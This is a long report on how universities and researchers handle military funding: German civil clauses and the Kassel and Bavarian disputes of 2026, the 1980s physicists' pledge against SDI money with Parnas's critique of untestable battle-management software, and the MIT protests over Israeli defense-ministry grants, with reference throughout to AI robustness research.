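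A civil clause in state law binds the state's public universities, and only the state parliament can remove it. *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), a list by the campaign Hochschulen für den Frieden, names six states that had put one in their university laws: Lower Saxony (1993), Thuringia (2006), Hesse (2010), Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia (both 2014), and Bremen (2015). Lower Saxony's clause lasted until 2002. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its clause in 2019 and left the decision to the universities.

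Far more clauses come from the universities' own senates, the elected bodies that vote on their statutes. Kiel's senate, for example, put one in the preamble of the university's statute in 2008. Senates can also weaken clauses, as Paderborn's senate in North Rhine-Westphalia did on July 8, 2026. The student parliament said this change abolished the clause in practice. It also complained that the university's leaders, who had proposed the change, apparently hadn't wanted the rest of the university to take part (Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn's *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel*).

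### What binds and what only exhorts

Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences separate from the University of Bremen, adopted its own clause in June 2012. The text, given in Junge Welt's *Beschluß* (2012), first states that study, teaching and research serve only peaceful purposes. The senate then rejects participation in projects with a military use or aim, and calls on the university's members to refuse such topics and funding for them. The clause asks members to refuse this funding rather than requiring them to, although its opening sentence reads like a rule for everyone.

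The University of Kassel's clause, in force from 2013 until November 2026, committed research and teaching "exclusively" to peaceful goals but added only that they *should* serve civilian purposes. In German legal drafting, "should" (sollen) normally sets a rule that allows exceptions in unusual cases.

These differences would matter to AI robustness researchers. Suppose a defense ministry offers a professor a grant to prove a general limit on how far small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. Under Hochschule Bremen's text, the professor would have to ask whether the ministry's purpose gives the project a military aim, and if so, the senate wants the money refused. Kassel's old text didn't mention funders, so the professor could have argued that the theorem was just as useful for medical scanners and was therefore oriented toward civilian use, as the text required. Adjusting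 a detector to a particular drone's sensors would have been very hard to defend under either text.

### How universities check compliance

At Kassel, the penalty for breaking the old clause was that the researchers involved got no extra money from the university, according to Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of a staff campaign to keep the clause. This might matter little to a professor with a large outside grant. The campaign wanted a stronger arrangement, with an elected ethics commission that had its own budget, was independent of the senate and the university's leadership, and made decisions binding on the university. It also wanted a university-wide poll before any future change to the clause.

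The student government at the Technical University of Darmstadt, AStA TU Darmstadt, expected less from formal decisions. In a paper, it describes a civil clause as a continuing process in which researchers are asked to consider the possible uses of their work, particularly if it could suit weapons that international conventions ban. This approach is more realistic for basic research, but it leaves the judgment to the researcher who wants to do the project.

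Students often check compliance with civil clauses themselves. In October 2025, three groups in Hamburg's student parliament proposed a motion alleging that the science faculty was breaking its clause by working with Thales, a French defense company (Studierendenparlament der Universität Hamburg, *Prüfung auf Einhaltung der Zivilklausel!*, 2025). They demanded an immediate end to the cooperation and better public funding for the university, arguing that a shortage of money lets arms companies fill the gap. The allegation comes from political opponents of the project and is not a finding of a breach. Thales also makes civilian products, so settling the matter would require examining the contract.

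### Whose freedom a clause protects or limits

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of research. Opponents of civil clauses argue that this freedom belongs to each scholar, so a university can't stop a professor from choosing a military topic. AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause*, a student government's guide to the debate, attributes this view to many scientific associations and to conservative and right-wing parties.

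Supporters reply that universities' right to govern themselves includes setting ethical standards and choosing research partners. The Kassel campaign calls a clause a voluntary restriction rather than a law. The restriction is voluntary for the university as a whole, but not for a professor whom the senate outvoted.

The strength of the objection probably depends on the penalty. A university that declines to add its own money to a military project interferes with a professor much less than one that forbids the project. Kassel's old clause may have been easier to defend legally because it was so weak.

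The legal doubts have made some universities cautious. In April 2026 the senate of the Universität Potsdam (2026) corrected its minutes to state that some court rulings have found that civil clauses in university rules violate freedom of research. The corrected sentence cites none of these rulings, and adds that the university can still discuss in general whether it wants a clause.

### Bavaria's ban and the decision of March 2026

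Bavaria went further than the states that dropped their civil clauses by forbidding its universities to have one, under a law of July 2024 that took effect that August. The provision, in Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 20 Freiheit von Kunst, Wissenschaft und Studium*, also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. Under another part of the law, universities were expected to cooperate with the armed forces, and were required to if the state's science ministry, at the forces' request, found it necessary for national security.

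A trade union and many other applicants challenged the law through a *Popularklage*, a procedure that lets anyone ask Bavaria's constitutional court to test a state law against the fundamental rights in the state constitution. The court's decision, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), sets out both sides' arguments. The applicants called civil clauses a direct expression of universities' ethical responsibility. The state government called its provision a "ban on a ban" that protects scholars who want to do military research. It added that the law prohibits only a total exclusion of military work, so a university may still name nonmilitary research as its main focus.

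The court struck down the duty to cooperate because only the federal parliament may legislate on defense, and the judges found that Bavaria had clearly done so. The duty also restricted academic freedom, and so violated that right. Because the decision rests on which parliament may pass such a law, it doesn't establish that a similar federal law would be unconstitutional. The court left in place the softer rule that universities *should* cooperate, because it isn't specifically about defense.

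The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, which means that the applicants hadn't met the conditions for a full review. Its reasons still say a good deal about the dispute:

- **The individual scholar.** The ban doesn't restrict scholars' freedom, and in fact favors it, because it stops a university from limiting their research aims. Nobody has to do military research, and anyone may keep to civilian work.
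- **The university's academic freedom.** Universities can normally invoke this freedom against the state. But a civil clause excludes some research instead of protecting researchers' independence, so this freedom doesn't cover it.
- **The university's self-government.** The ban does affect universities' power to write their own statutes. The court left open whether they have an enforceable right to self-government. Even if they do, only they could bring that claim, and no university or faculty was among the applicants.

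A Bavarian university could therefore still challenge the ban in court, but probably only by invoking its right to self-government. Erlangen-Nuremberg might be a candidate, since the 2018 campaign list includes a clause there from November 2016. It would be suing the state that funds it to defend a clause that some of its professors may dislike.

The court was deciding whether a state may forbid civil clauses. It didn't rule that a university in another state violates anyone's rights by having one, though opponents of clauses elsewhere can quote its description of a clause as a limit on individual scholars.

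Under the decision, a Bavarian researcher who objects to military work can still refuse to do it. Members of a laboratory could presumably also agree among themselves to take no defense money, as long as the university doesn't turn the agreement into a rule.

### How Kassel changed its clause

Kassel's clause began as a student initiative. The senate must vote in favor twice to change the university's statute, and the first vote passed in June 2026. The second was due in July, but the university postponed it after protests. Students and a union warned that arms companies would gain influence over research (n-tv's *Uni Kassel ringt um Zivilklausel*, 2026). The university's leaders held two discussions for members of the university in October (University of Kassel's *Responsibility and Science*), and the senate approved the change on November 4.

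The table compares the old clause with the draft that passed in June, both as the staff campaign quotes them.

| | Clause from 2013 | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Exclusively peaceful goals | Preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy |
| Civilian purpose | Research and teaching should serve civilian purposes, and research is oriented toward civilian use, particularly when it develops technical systems | No such requirement |
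| Military use | Excluded by implication | Researchers are aware that civilian and potentially military uses are hard to separate |
| Responsibility | The same standard for everyone | Researchers act responsibly and contribute to peaceful coexistence |
| Procedure | None in the clause | The university supports researchers through "an orderly procedure" |

Hog (2026), in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, quoted the draft in slightly different words the day before the final vote, so the adopted text may not match the June version exactly. Hog reads it the same way, noting that it no longer explicitly excludes research for military purposes and relies on researchers' own responsibility. The argument that the military keeps the peace through deterrence would easily fit the new aims.

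### The case for the change, and the case against it

Stephan Theobald, a professor of hydraulic engineering and speaker of the university senate, gave his personal reasons in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*. He has never done arms research and doesn't intend to. He said that people inside and outside the university had understood the old clause as a prohibition, although a university statute can only appeal to researchers and can't override the Basic Law. He values freedom of research because it would also protect him if a future minister told him to stop studying climate change.

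Theobald's other reason was *dual use*, meaning that the same result can have civilian and military applications. A drone with a thermal camera can find people lost in a forest or locate soldiers to attack. He thinks that in many fields the difference between civilian and military technology appears only when someone uses it.

Stefan Stache, who holds a senate seat for the union's list, answered in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that civilian goods have always had military uses. He said that the purpose of the research is what matters, and that people can tell a civilian purpose from a military one. Nina Blasse, also of the staff campaign, said that weakening the clause at a time of rapid rearmament sent the wrong signal in a city that war had destroyed.

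Stache's test works well for the thermal camera if the grant proposal names a rescue service or an army as the user. It works less well for basic research, where the professor may want to prove a theorem while the sponsor wants a better weapon. Theobald's legal argument also has a weakness, because if the old clause could never forbid anything, changing it gave researchers no new freedom. The change probably matters because people had obeyed the clause, or at least thought it would be awkward to ignore.

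### The student vote and the occupation

In a student referendum before the final vote, 82% backed keeping the old clause. Neither the staff campaign nor GEW Hessen, the state branch of the education union, gives the turnout, so it's unclear how many of Kassel's 21,131 students voted to keep it. The campaign's petition had 876 signatures by November 3, including some from people outside the university. Nearly 50 signatories were professors, at most about one in six of the 319 on the regular staff.

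Critics also objected to the senate's composition. Professors hold nine of its 17 seats, enough to outvote everyone else if they agree. Students and academic staff have three seats each, and administrative and technical staff have two. There is one seat for every 35 professors and one for every 7,044 students. Theobald answered that people may criticize a decision but shouldn't question the senate's legitimacy.

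About 400 people demonstrated during the senate's meeting, according to the union. Afterwards students occupied a lecture hall (Dünkler (2026), in *Studentenprotest an der Uni Kassel*), and police ended the occupation early the next morning (Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026)). The most detailed account comes from a strongly partisan source, World Socialist Web Site's *German university calls in police to suppress protests* (2026). It reports about 100 occupiers and quotes an open letter in which university employees said the students had waited hours for water, food and toilets. It also reports that the university withdrew its trespass complaint, while police went on investigating 47 people for alleged violations of the state's assembly law. Three complaints concerned assaults on officers.

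### Japan's return to defense grants

Japan relied on its scientists' public commitments instead of clauses in university statutes. In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 statements against military research in response to a grant program that the defense ministry had opened to universities in 2015. The council could not forbid applications, but it warned that the ministry would be too closely involved in the research and asked universities to review whether proposed projects were appropriate.

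Many universities stayed away from the program at first but were returning to it by 2026. The council had also softened its position, acknowledging in 2022 that it was no longer realistic to separate research with potential military uses from research without them, which is close to Theobald's argument at Kassel. A Japanese university that wanted to apply again could change its own policy without the two senate votes that Kassel needed.

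## The boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative funding

Researchers can also refuse defense money collectively without a university rule such as a civil clause. By May 1986, about 6,500 American professors and graduate students had pledged not to accept funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program nicknamed "Star Wars". A pledge binds only the people who sign it, so nobody loses the freedom to do military research by being outvoted in a university senate. It can still put pressure on colleagues who don't want to sign.

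### Why missile defense depended on software

President Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, when he asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan was to attack Soviet missiles at several points in their flight. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the program on computing, described the problem in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, and perhaps decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defense may then have a final 40 seconds to stop the warheads as they fall through the atmosphere.

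If the Soviet Union launched 1,000 such missiles, the defense would face about 10,000 warheads as well as the decoys. "Battle management" software would have to track them all, pick out the real warheads, assign weapons on satellites and on the ground, and check whether each shot had worked. Even excellent lasers and sensors would be useless if this software failed. Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular publication to explain this.

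### Parnas's argument about testing

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the SDI computing panel in 1985 and resigned that June. The panel paid $1,000 a day, according to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the magazine *Science for the People*. Parnas had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since the early 1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* described him as the first scientist known to have quit after the SDI office hired him.

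*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays Parnas submitted with his resignation. He wrote that he didn't object to weapons development in general, and that his conclusions applied to this program in particular.

He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a well-designed analog system, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can calculate how the system will behave between the points they have tested. Software has no such guarantee, because one altered condition can send a program down a completely different path. There are also too many paths to test them all. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a trillion combinations.

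In practice, software becomes reliable because people use it, see it fail and fix it. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He argued that SDI would allow nothing similar:

- The Soviet Union could change its missiles, decoys and tactics, so programmers couldn't know exactly what the software had to do.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
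- The war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

The software might happen to work, but nobody would have good reason to trust it. Parnas thought mathematical proofs wouldn't solve the problem, because they show only that a program meets its specification, and here the specification could be wrong. He didn't expect artificial intelligence to help either.

Parnas's last essay was about research funding. Colleagues had told him that the software was impossible but that SDI should continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, since the public was paying for a promised defense. He also thought most of the DoD officials who chose software projects were poorly qualified to judge them, so the program would be an inefficient way to fund good work.

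### The Eastport group's reply

The rest of the Eastport Study Group reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready within several years. But they accepted part of Parnas's case, calling battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and criticizing contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and treating the software as an accessory.

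The group proposed making the parts of the system less dependent on one another. Satellites would work in small groups that could act on their own. Tight coordination, for instance to stop two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20% in some cases and made the system harder to test.

The group admitted that a full test was impossible, but pointed out that the United States can't fully test its nuclear missiles either. Planners gain confidence in the missiles by testing them one at a time. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect roughly 800 hits from 1,000, as long as one missile's failure doesn't cause another's. The same reasoning might apply to a loosely coordinated defense, with simulations filling some of the gaps.

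The weak point is the assumption that the satellites would fail independently. If they all run the same software and it misclassifies a new decoy as a warhead, they may all fail together, however well each did against the old decoys. Parnas had written that the only software he knew of that coped well with failures did so where, among other conditions, the failures were predictable and independent.

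The two sides were also judging the system against different goals. Parnas had in mind a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, as Reagan had promised. The group expected early versions to stop only enough warheads to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. Software that nobody could trust to protect a city might still meet this second goal.

Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum debated two panel members, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, at MIT that autumn. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as large, complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and thought Seitz had explained how to build the system but not how to test it. The panel's written report covers testing in more detail, but its answer still relies on failures being independent.

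### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which sponsored the debate, grew out of a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that its members disagreed about whether to call military computing wrong or just explain what computers couldn't do reliably. Brian Cantwell Smith, its first president, favored the technical argument, and CPSR mostly used it against SDI. This made it easier to work with people like Parnas, who didn't share all of the group's objections to military computing. CPSR circulated his essays and toured the country with a slide show about the risks of computers in war.

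CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89. It fell quickly as the Cold War ended, and the group turned increasingly to online civil liberties. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* later announced that the group had dissolved.

CPSR also opposed DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1983 program to develop AI for uses such as an autonomous vehicle and an assistant for pilots. CPSR's leaders raised a robustness concern, warning that AI systems could act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated. But Finn and DuPont found that the program had broad support among computer scientists because its managers had experience funding their field. Strategic Computing resembles today's defense AI programs more closely than SDI does, and there seems to have been no comparable pledge against it.

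### The pledge and its signers

In 1984 the SDI office set up a branch to bring universities into the program. Its recruiting drew about 3,000 inquiries the following spring, and the branch boasted that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming".

Some physicists wanted to show that many scientists felt differently. John Kogut and Michael Weissman began a petition at the University of Illinois, while Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, began another at Cornell. The petitions later merged. Physics Today reported that some opponents at Cornell had first wanted to ban SDI research from campus. The university's vice president for research believed they dropped the idea because letting political and moral views decide what others could study would set a dangerous precedent.

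Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, gives the full text of the pledge. The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that a reliable shield for the population was impossible and that a limited one would speed up the arms race. They also warned that SDI money could bring secrecy into unclassified work. This concern was reasonable, because DoD put all of the university branch's funding in category 6.3, advanced technology development. The signers also argued that taking part would lend their universities' prestige to the program and help it win support in Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", but the pledge didn't mention other military money.

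Volunteers circulated the pledge in their own departments, and the organizers publicized the share of each faculty that had signed. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* has the best count by rank, from May 1986. The table adds figures for particular departments, including two from NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

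| Group | Signers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Physics Today |
| The 20 top-rated physics departments | 57% of faculty | Science for the People |
| Illinois physics | 53 of 73 faculty | Physics Today |
| Harvard physics | One-third | The Harvard Crimson |
| Princeton physics | 75% of faculty | NZPA-Reuter |
| Princeton mathematics | 60% of faculty | NZPA-Reuter |
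| 112 physical science and engineering departments | At least half the faculty in each | Science for the People |

By early 1988 the American total was only a little over 7,000, so most signers had signed in the first year.

The organizers also circulated the pledge among computer scientists, but there seems to be no national count of how many signed. Eight people at Berkeley, including the prominent theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, issued a separate refusal, *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). The evidence of a mass refusal is therefore strong for physicists but weak for computer scientists, even though the program's software was one of the best reasons to doubt it.

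Some critics of SDI also opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the program's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues.

### Starving the program of talent

In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office said the boycott had "absolutely no impact". The funding figures mostly support him. Measured in 1982 dollars, SDI money for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, just as the pledge was spreading. It fell to $101.3 million in 1987, but Congress was restricting the whole program by then.

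Nobody seems to have published a count of the academics who applied for SDI money despite the pledge. The 3,000 inquiries are not a good measure, because most probably came before the pledge and many may not have led to a proposal. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. The most likely participants worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were much closer to what SDI needed than most of physics. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. The program lost nothing when a theorist who would never have applied signed the pledge.

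The program's leaders seemed to feel some loss. James Ionson, who ran the university branch, had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but later said that two second-rate scientists were as good as a first-rate one. General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, said in 1986 that he was disappointed and would have liked many of the signers on his side. So the boycott may have lowered the quality of the research somewhat, but it didn't leave SDI short of people.

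### Persuading Congress and the public

A member of Congress had the pledge read into the Congressional Record, and its organizers regularly briefed senators and representatives. Senator J. Bennett Johnston said he knew of no other recent program that had provoked such an outpouring of concern from scientists.

It is hard to show that the boycott cut the budget. Physics Today reported in January 1987 that cuts the year before had already forced SDI to limit work on several technologies. By 1988 Congress was trying to cut $2 billion from a $5.7 billion request. A congressional aide told Science for the People that the boycott had contributed but couldn't say how much. Even the magazine, which sympathized with the boycott, said the boycott's exact effect was perhaps impossible to measure.

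Congress had many other reasons to cut SDI funding. Money was tight, and scientists at government and company laboratories also criticized the program in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which eventually had more than 2,100 signatures. In March 1987, after interviews with more than 60 SDI scientists, Johnston and another senator reported that an early system would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. A month later the American Physical Society found that it would take at least ten years of research only to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. Those two studies came too late to explain the first cuts, but they probably mattered more to the 1988 budget than another few hundred signatures. Even with the full $2 billion cut, SDI would have had nearly four times its 1983 budget.

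There is little sign that the boycott changed public opinion. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought that a Star Wars system could work. In November 58% did, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Gronlund once spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

The boycott helped correct the impression that scientists supported SDI. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned a random survey of 549 physicists, which confirmed that the signers weren't an unusual minority. In the survey, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, and 29% disagreed. But 77% favored basic laboratory research on it, so many physicists opposed the program without opposing the kind of research a university might do for it.

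### Keeping one's own hands clean

Anyone who kept the promise achieved this aim for SDI. Most signers gave up little, because they could keep their other grants, but they still took some risk. An Army laboratory at Illinois ordered its staff to stop working with scientists who publicly opposed SDI, and withdrew the order only after heavy criticism. A senior DoD official told the Senate that he wasn't keen to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research.

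Some people went further than the pledge required. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, gave up 20 years of Air Force-funded work on optical computing and concentrated on medical imaging. Parnas expected to lose his military contracts when he spoke out, and was surprised to keep them. But in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he no longer wanted contracts from the US military, which he had come to see as a threat to security. He still wouldn't rule out working on weapons, and thought more precise ones could be worth developing.

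### Whether AI researchers could do the same

The pledge was workable partly because it was narrow. SDI was a single new program, few academics yet depended on it, and a signer could refuse its money without refusing DARPA's or the Navy's. AI researchers could make a similar promise about one new program, such as DARPA's SABER. They would lose far more funding by refusing all defense money for AI, because university computer science depends heavily on DoD. Such a pledge would also be harder to define, because AI Forge combines DARPA with the civilian NSF. The field already depended on defense money during the SDI years, when the Pentagon oversaw more than half of federal research in mathematics and computer science and more than 80% in electrical engineering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*.

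SDI's opponents also didn't have to agree about the military. In the survey of physicists, more people approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. Someone who supported all three could still sign the pledge on the grounds that the shield wouldn't work. That argument mostly doesn't apply to AI robustness research, which is often useful and which safety researchers want to succeed. A Cornell professor who refused all DoD money pointed out at the time that lots of weapons do work, and said that was all the more reason not to work on them. An AI pledge would probably need moral agreement about military work, which is much harder to get.

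Parnas's argument still applies to an autonomous weapon that its makers can't test against a real, adapting enemy. But it's an argument against relying on the weapon, and someone who accepts the argument might want more research on testing, including DoD-funded research.

The SDI office wanted professors partly for their prestige, which gave their refusal some political value. AE Studio's hope that successful AICRAFT pilots would bring in more government money suggests that researchers' participation still has political value. But DoD can now also turn to the companies that build the leading models. Employees of those companies are in much the same position as the laboratory scientists of 1986, who usually couldn't choose their funders. Physics Today explained that for some of those scientists, a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign, so they wrote to Congress instead.

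## Answering campus protests over defense funding since 2024

Most of the physicists who boycotted SDI promised to refuse money they didn't yet have. Campus protesters since 2024 have often made a harder demand, that a professor or university give up an award already paying for research and students' salaries. The best-documented case is at MIT, where students and staff objected to research for Israel's defense ministry after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

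### The projects at MIT

The MIT Coalition for Palestine, which represents 19 student and faculty groups, found many of the details in the university's grant-tracking software. In December 2024 it reported that the ministry had provided more than $3.7 million since 2015, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025). The coalition seems to have adjusted this figure for inflation, because the records show about $3.2 million of spending from fiscal 2015 to 2023. The university's figures are similar. *Documents Reveal Trail of Unreported Millions From Israeli Military to U.S. Universities* (Hussain, 2026) gives MIT's total as $4 million for fiscal 2015 to 2024, plus $290,000 in fiscal 2025.

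About 42% of the spending in the records went to six projects on autonomous systems or algorithms:

| Project | Spending, fiscal 2015–2023 |
|---|---|
| Path planning for pursuit and evasion | $360,000 |
| Long-term underwater monitoring | $300,000 |
| Autonomous underwater docking | $253,000 |
| Teams of different vehicles at sea | $210,000 |
| Data compression with coresets | $175,000 |
| Autonomous robot swarms | $55,000 |

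The rest paid for work on subjects such as lasers, magnetic sensing and quantum computing. The coalition argued that the underwater research could help Israel enforce its sea blockade of Gaza, and that the swarm research could help it use armed drones. Both arguments are about possible uses, so they are weaker than evidence that Israeli forces used MIT's results.

The Israeli ministry's funding was small for MIT. The DoD funded $135 million of research there in fiscal 2024, more than 400 times what the ministry funded in fiscal 2025.

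### The argument over coresets

The most bitter dispute was about Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and her project on coresets. A *coreset* is a small, weighted selection from a large data set that gives nearly the same answers as the whole. If P is the full data, C is the coreset and q is any model one might fit, then

(1 − ε) × cost(P, q) ≤ cost(C, q) ≤ (1 + ε) × cost(P, q)

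where cost measures how badly the model fits, and ε is the error one is willing to accept. A robot with a million position readings might therefore fit a path to a few hundred of them and lose very little accuracy.

The coalition wrote in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that Rus's algorithms had applications in "multirobot security defense and surveillance". The newspaper retracted the article, and its publisher wrote in *NOTICE* (Montemayor, 2024) that the work was basic science and couldn't be used in drones, contrary to the coalition's claim. Rus helped identify the errors, so the retraction mostly gives her side and isn't an independent finding. In an open letter, *Dorm Spam Response to Sally 07/09/25* (2025), campaigners replied that one co-author of a paper from the project worked for Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and that another collaborator had presented the research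 there.

Both accounts could be accurate. A company that makes drones could well want a general method for shrinking data, even though the method isn't a drone component. The co-author's job is evidence of the company's interest, but it doesn't show that any weapon uses the method.

The two sides also disagreed about who funded the grant. Montemayor wrote that the US government did, while the campaigners called it Israeli military money. Responsible Statecraft's *Scientists at 30 US schools have done military research for Israel* describes an arrangement that would explain both claims. The Israeli ministry buys research from American universities with US military aid, through the same program it uses to buy fighter jets. The contracts count as sales of defense goods and services, but they can be exempt from export controls as fundamental research if the results are published.

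The Algemeiner's *MIT Jewish Alumni Group Urges Action on Campus Antisemitism After Smear Campaign* reports that the coalition also put up "Wanted" posters with Rus's face. MIT's provost and chancellor had already written that people may question research and its funding but may not intimidate colleagues, and had referred students for discipline. A researcher in this position may face a fair question about a contract and a threat to their staff in the same week. It is still worthwhile to answer the question, and doing so doesn't excuse the threat.

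### The votes and the failed negotiations

*Our Intifada* (2024), a campaigner's essay in The Tech, reports that 63.7% of voters in a March 2024 undergraduate referendum wanted MIT to cut its research and financial ties with the ministry, and that the graduate student union passed a similar measure in April with 70.5% support. The Intercept describes the undergraduate vote as a call for a ceasefire, so it's unclear exactly what the students voted on. Both accounts describe turnout as exceptionally high, but neither gives a figure.

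Students set up an encampment on April 21. They wanted MIT to end the Israeli ministry's current contracts, reject renewals, and pay graduate students and staff who lost their funding as a result. One draft agreement would instead have had MIT work with faculty and students on a binding system for evaluating foreign sponsors, then test it on the ministry's projects within days.

The talks lasted almost two weeks and ended without a deal. In *Actions this morning*, MIT's president, Kornbluth (2024), wrote that the university couldn't meet the main demand in a principled way "that respected the academic freedom of our faculty". She had the camp cleared on May 10, and police arrested the ten people who remained. The chancellor's office said that three active contracts with the Israeli military were worth $180,000 in total, and that there were compelling reasons not to end agreements that individual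 professors had made lawfully.

The protesters' best reply was that MIT had ended foreign research ties before. It dropped the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, in 2020 after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and the Skolkovo Institute in Moscow in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. MIT could perhaps distinguish an institutional partnership from contracts that professors had sought themselves. But by the campaigners' count, the break with Skolkovo affected 45 grants held by 26 lead researchers, and MIT offered transitional funding. If that is right, academic freedom didn't prevent MIT from acting then, and it needed to explain why Israel was different.

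Some faculty and alumni pressed the same point. In *Remarks at May 17, 2024 MIT Special Faculty Meeting*, given a week after the arrests, Ghachem (2024) quoted a 1969 statement that described the same academic freedom objection to ending war research at MIT. A group of alumni wrote in The Tech (2024) that the conflict with academic freedom was "not at all obvious to us".

### What the MIT campaign achieved

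Rus's grant ended in November 2024. Kornbluth, quoted in the campaigners' letter, said it had run for its planned four years and had not ended because of pressure. The clearest success came the following summer, when a student group found another ministry project and publicized it on Instagram. *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (The Intercept, 2025) reports that Markus Buehler, a civil engineering professor, withdrew from the project shortly afterwards. Responsible Statecraft calls it a proposed contract, which would have been much easier to leave than a project already paying students.

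According to the campaign's essay, one laboratory head promised staff not to renew Israeli funding, and pressure led MIT to remove a Lockheed Martin seed fund for work in Israel from its grant listings. It would be unwise to count the second claim as a victory, because MIT's *Updates from campus* (2023) lists a statement correcting "inaccurate assertions" about that fund.

MIT never agreed to stop taking the ministry's money, and in July 2025 the campaigners claimed that at least three of the ministry's grants were still running. Information about MIT's research funding also became harder to get. MIT restricted access to its grant software after the coalition's report. When students found another way in, it added more restrictions and warned that unauthorized users could face discipline. It also stopped publishing the "Brown Book", its report on sponsored research, and said this brought its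 reporting into line with federal requirements and typical practice. MIT maintains that research proposals aren't confidential and that funders can't make them so, but this assurance is weaker if people on campus can't find out which proposals exist.

### Open publication as a reply

Other American universities have had similar contracts. Responsible Statecraft counts at least 70 Israeli ministry projects at 30 or more universities since 2009. The University of California also restricted its funding database after students found some of these projects.

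A spokesperson for its Berkeley campus told Hussain that the university does only fundamental research, and that "every person in the world" can read the results. This answers the charge of secrecy well, but is a less complete answer to the charge of working for a military, because the ministry may get more than the papers. At least 11 of the contracts sent American scientists to Israel to work with researchers or ministry staff, and included money for presenting results to the ministry.

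Papers may also leave out what the sponsor wanted. In a 2015 proposal to the ministry, an engineer at the University of Illinois Chicago and an Israeli colleague called detecting buried explosives a major battlefield problem. Their paper on nearly identical experiments mentioned civilian uses such as mining and named no funder. The proposal may have exaggerated the work's military relevance to please the ministry, but readers can't judge that unless they know there was a sponsor.

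Some of the work that Responsible Statecraft describes is AI research. The ministry paid the computer scientist Kate Saenko $120,000 for research on describing video in words. Under a second contract, her group presented software for detecting kinds of objects that were new to it, which is a standard robustness problem.

Federal rules require universities to report foreign gifts and contracts only if they are worth $250,000 or more, and many of the Israeli ministry's awards are smaller. Hussain found that the University of Connecticut's audits record $668,456 from the ministry over nine fiscal years for predicting where projectiles land, but the government's latest list of foreign funding has no Israeli entry for the university. This may be because auditors often classify such awards as DoD money that passed through the ministry.

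### Reviews and alliances in Europe

The Swiss technology institute EPFL (2024) published an analysis of its relations with nine Israeli institutions and of its joint research projects, industry links, sponsors and donors. It checked whether these complied with Swiss government policy, and whether its researchers might be contributing directly to Israeli military operations in the occupied Palestinian territories. The analysis is much closer to the disclosure MIT's protesters wanted than anything MIT did. It also gives a professor something specific to dispute if the university has misunderstood a project.

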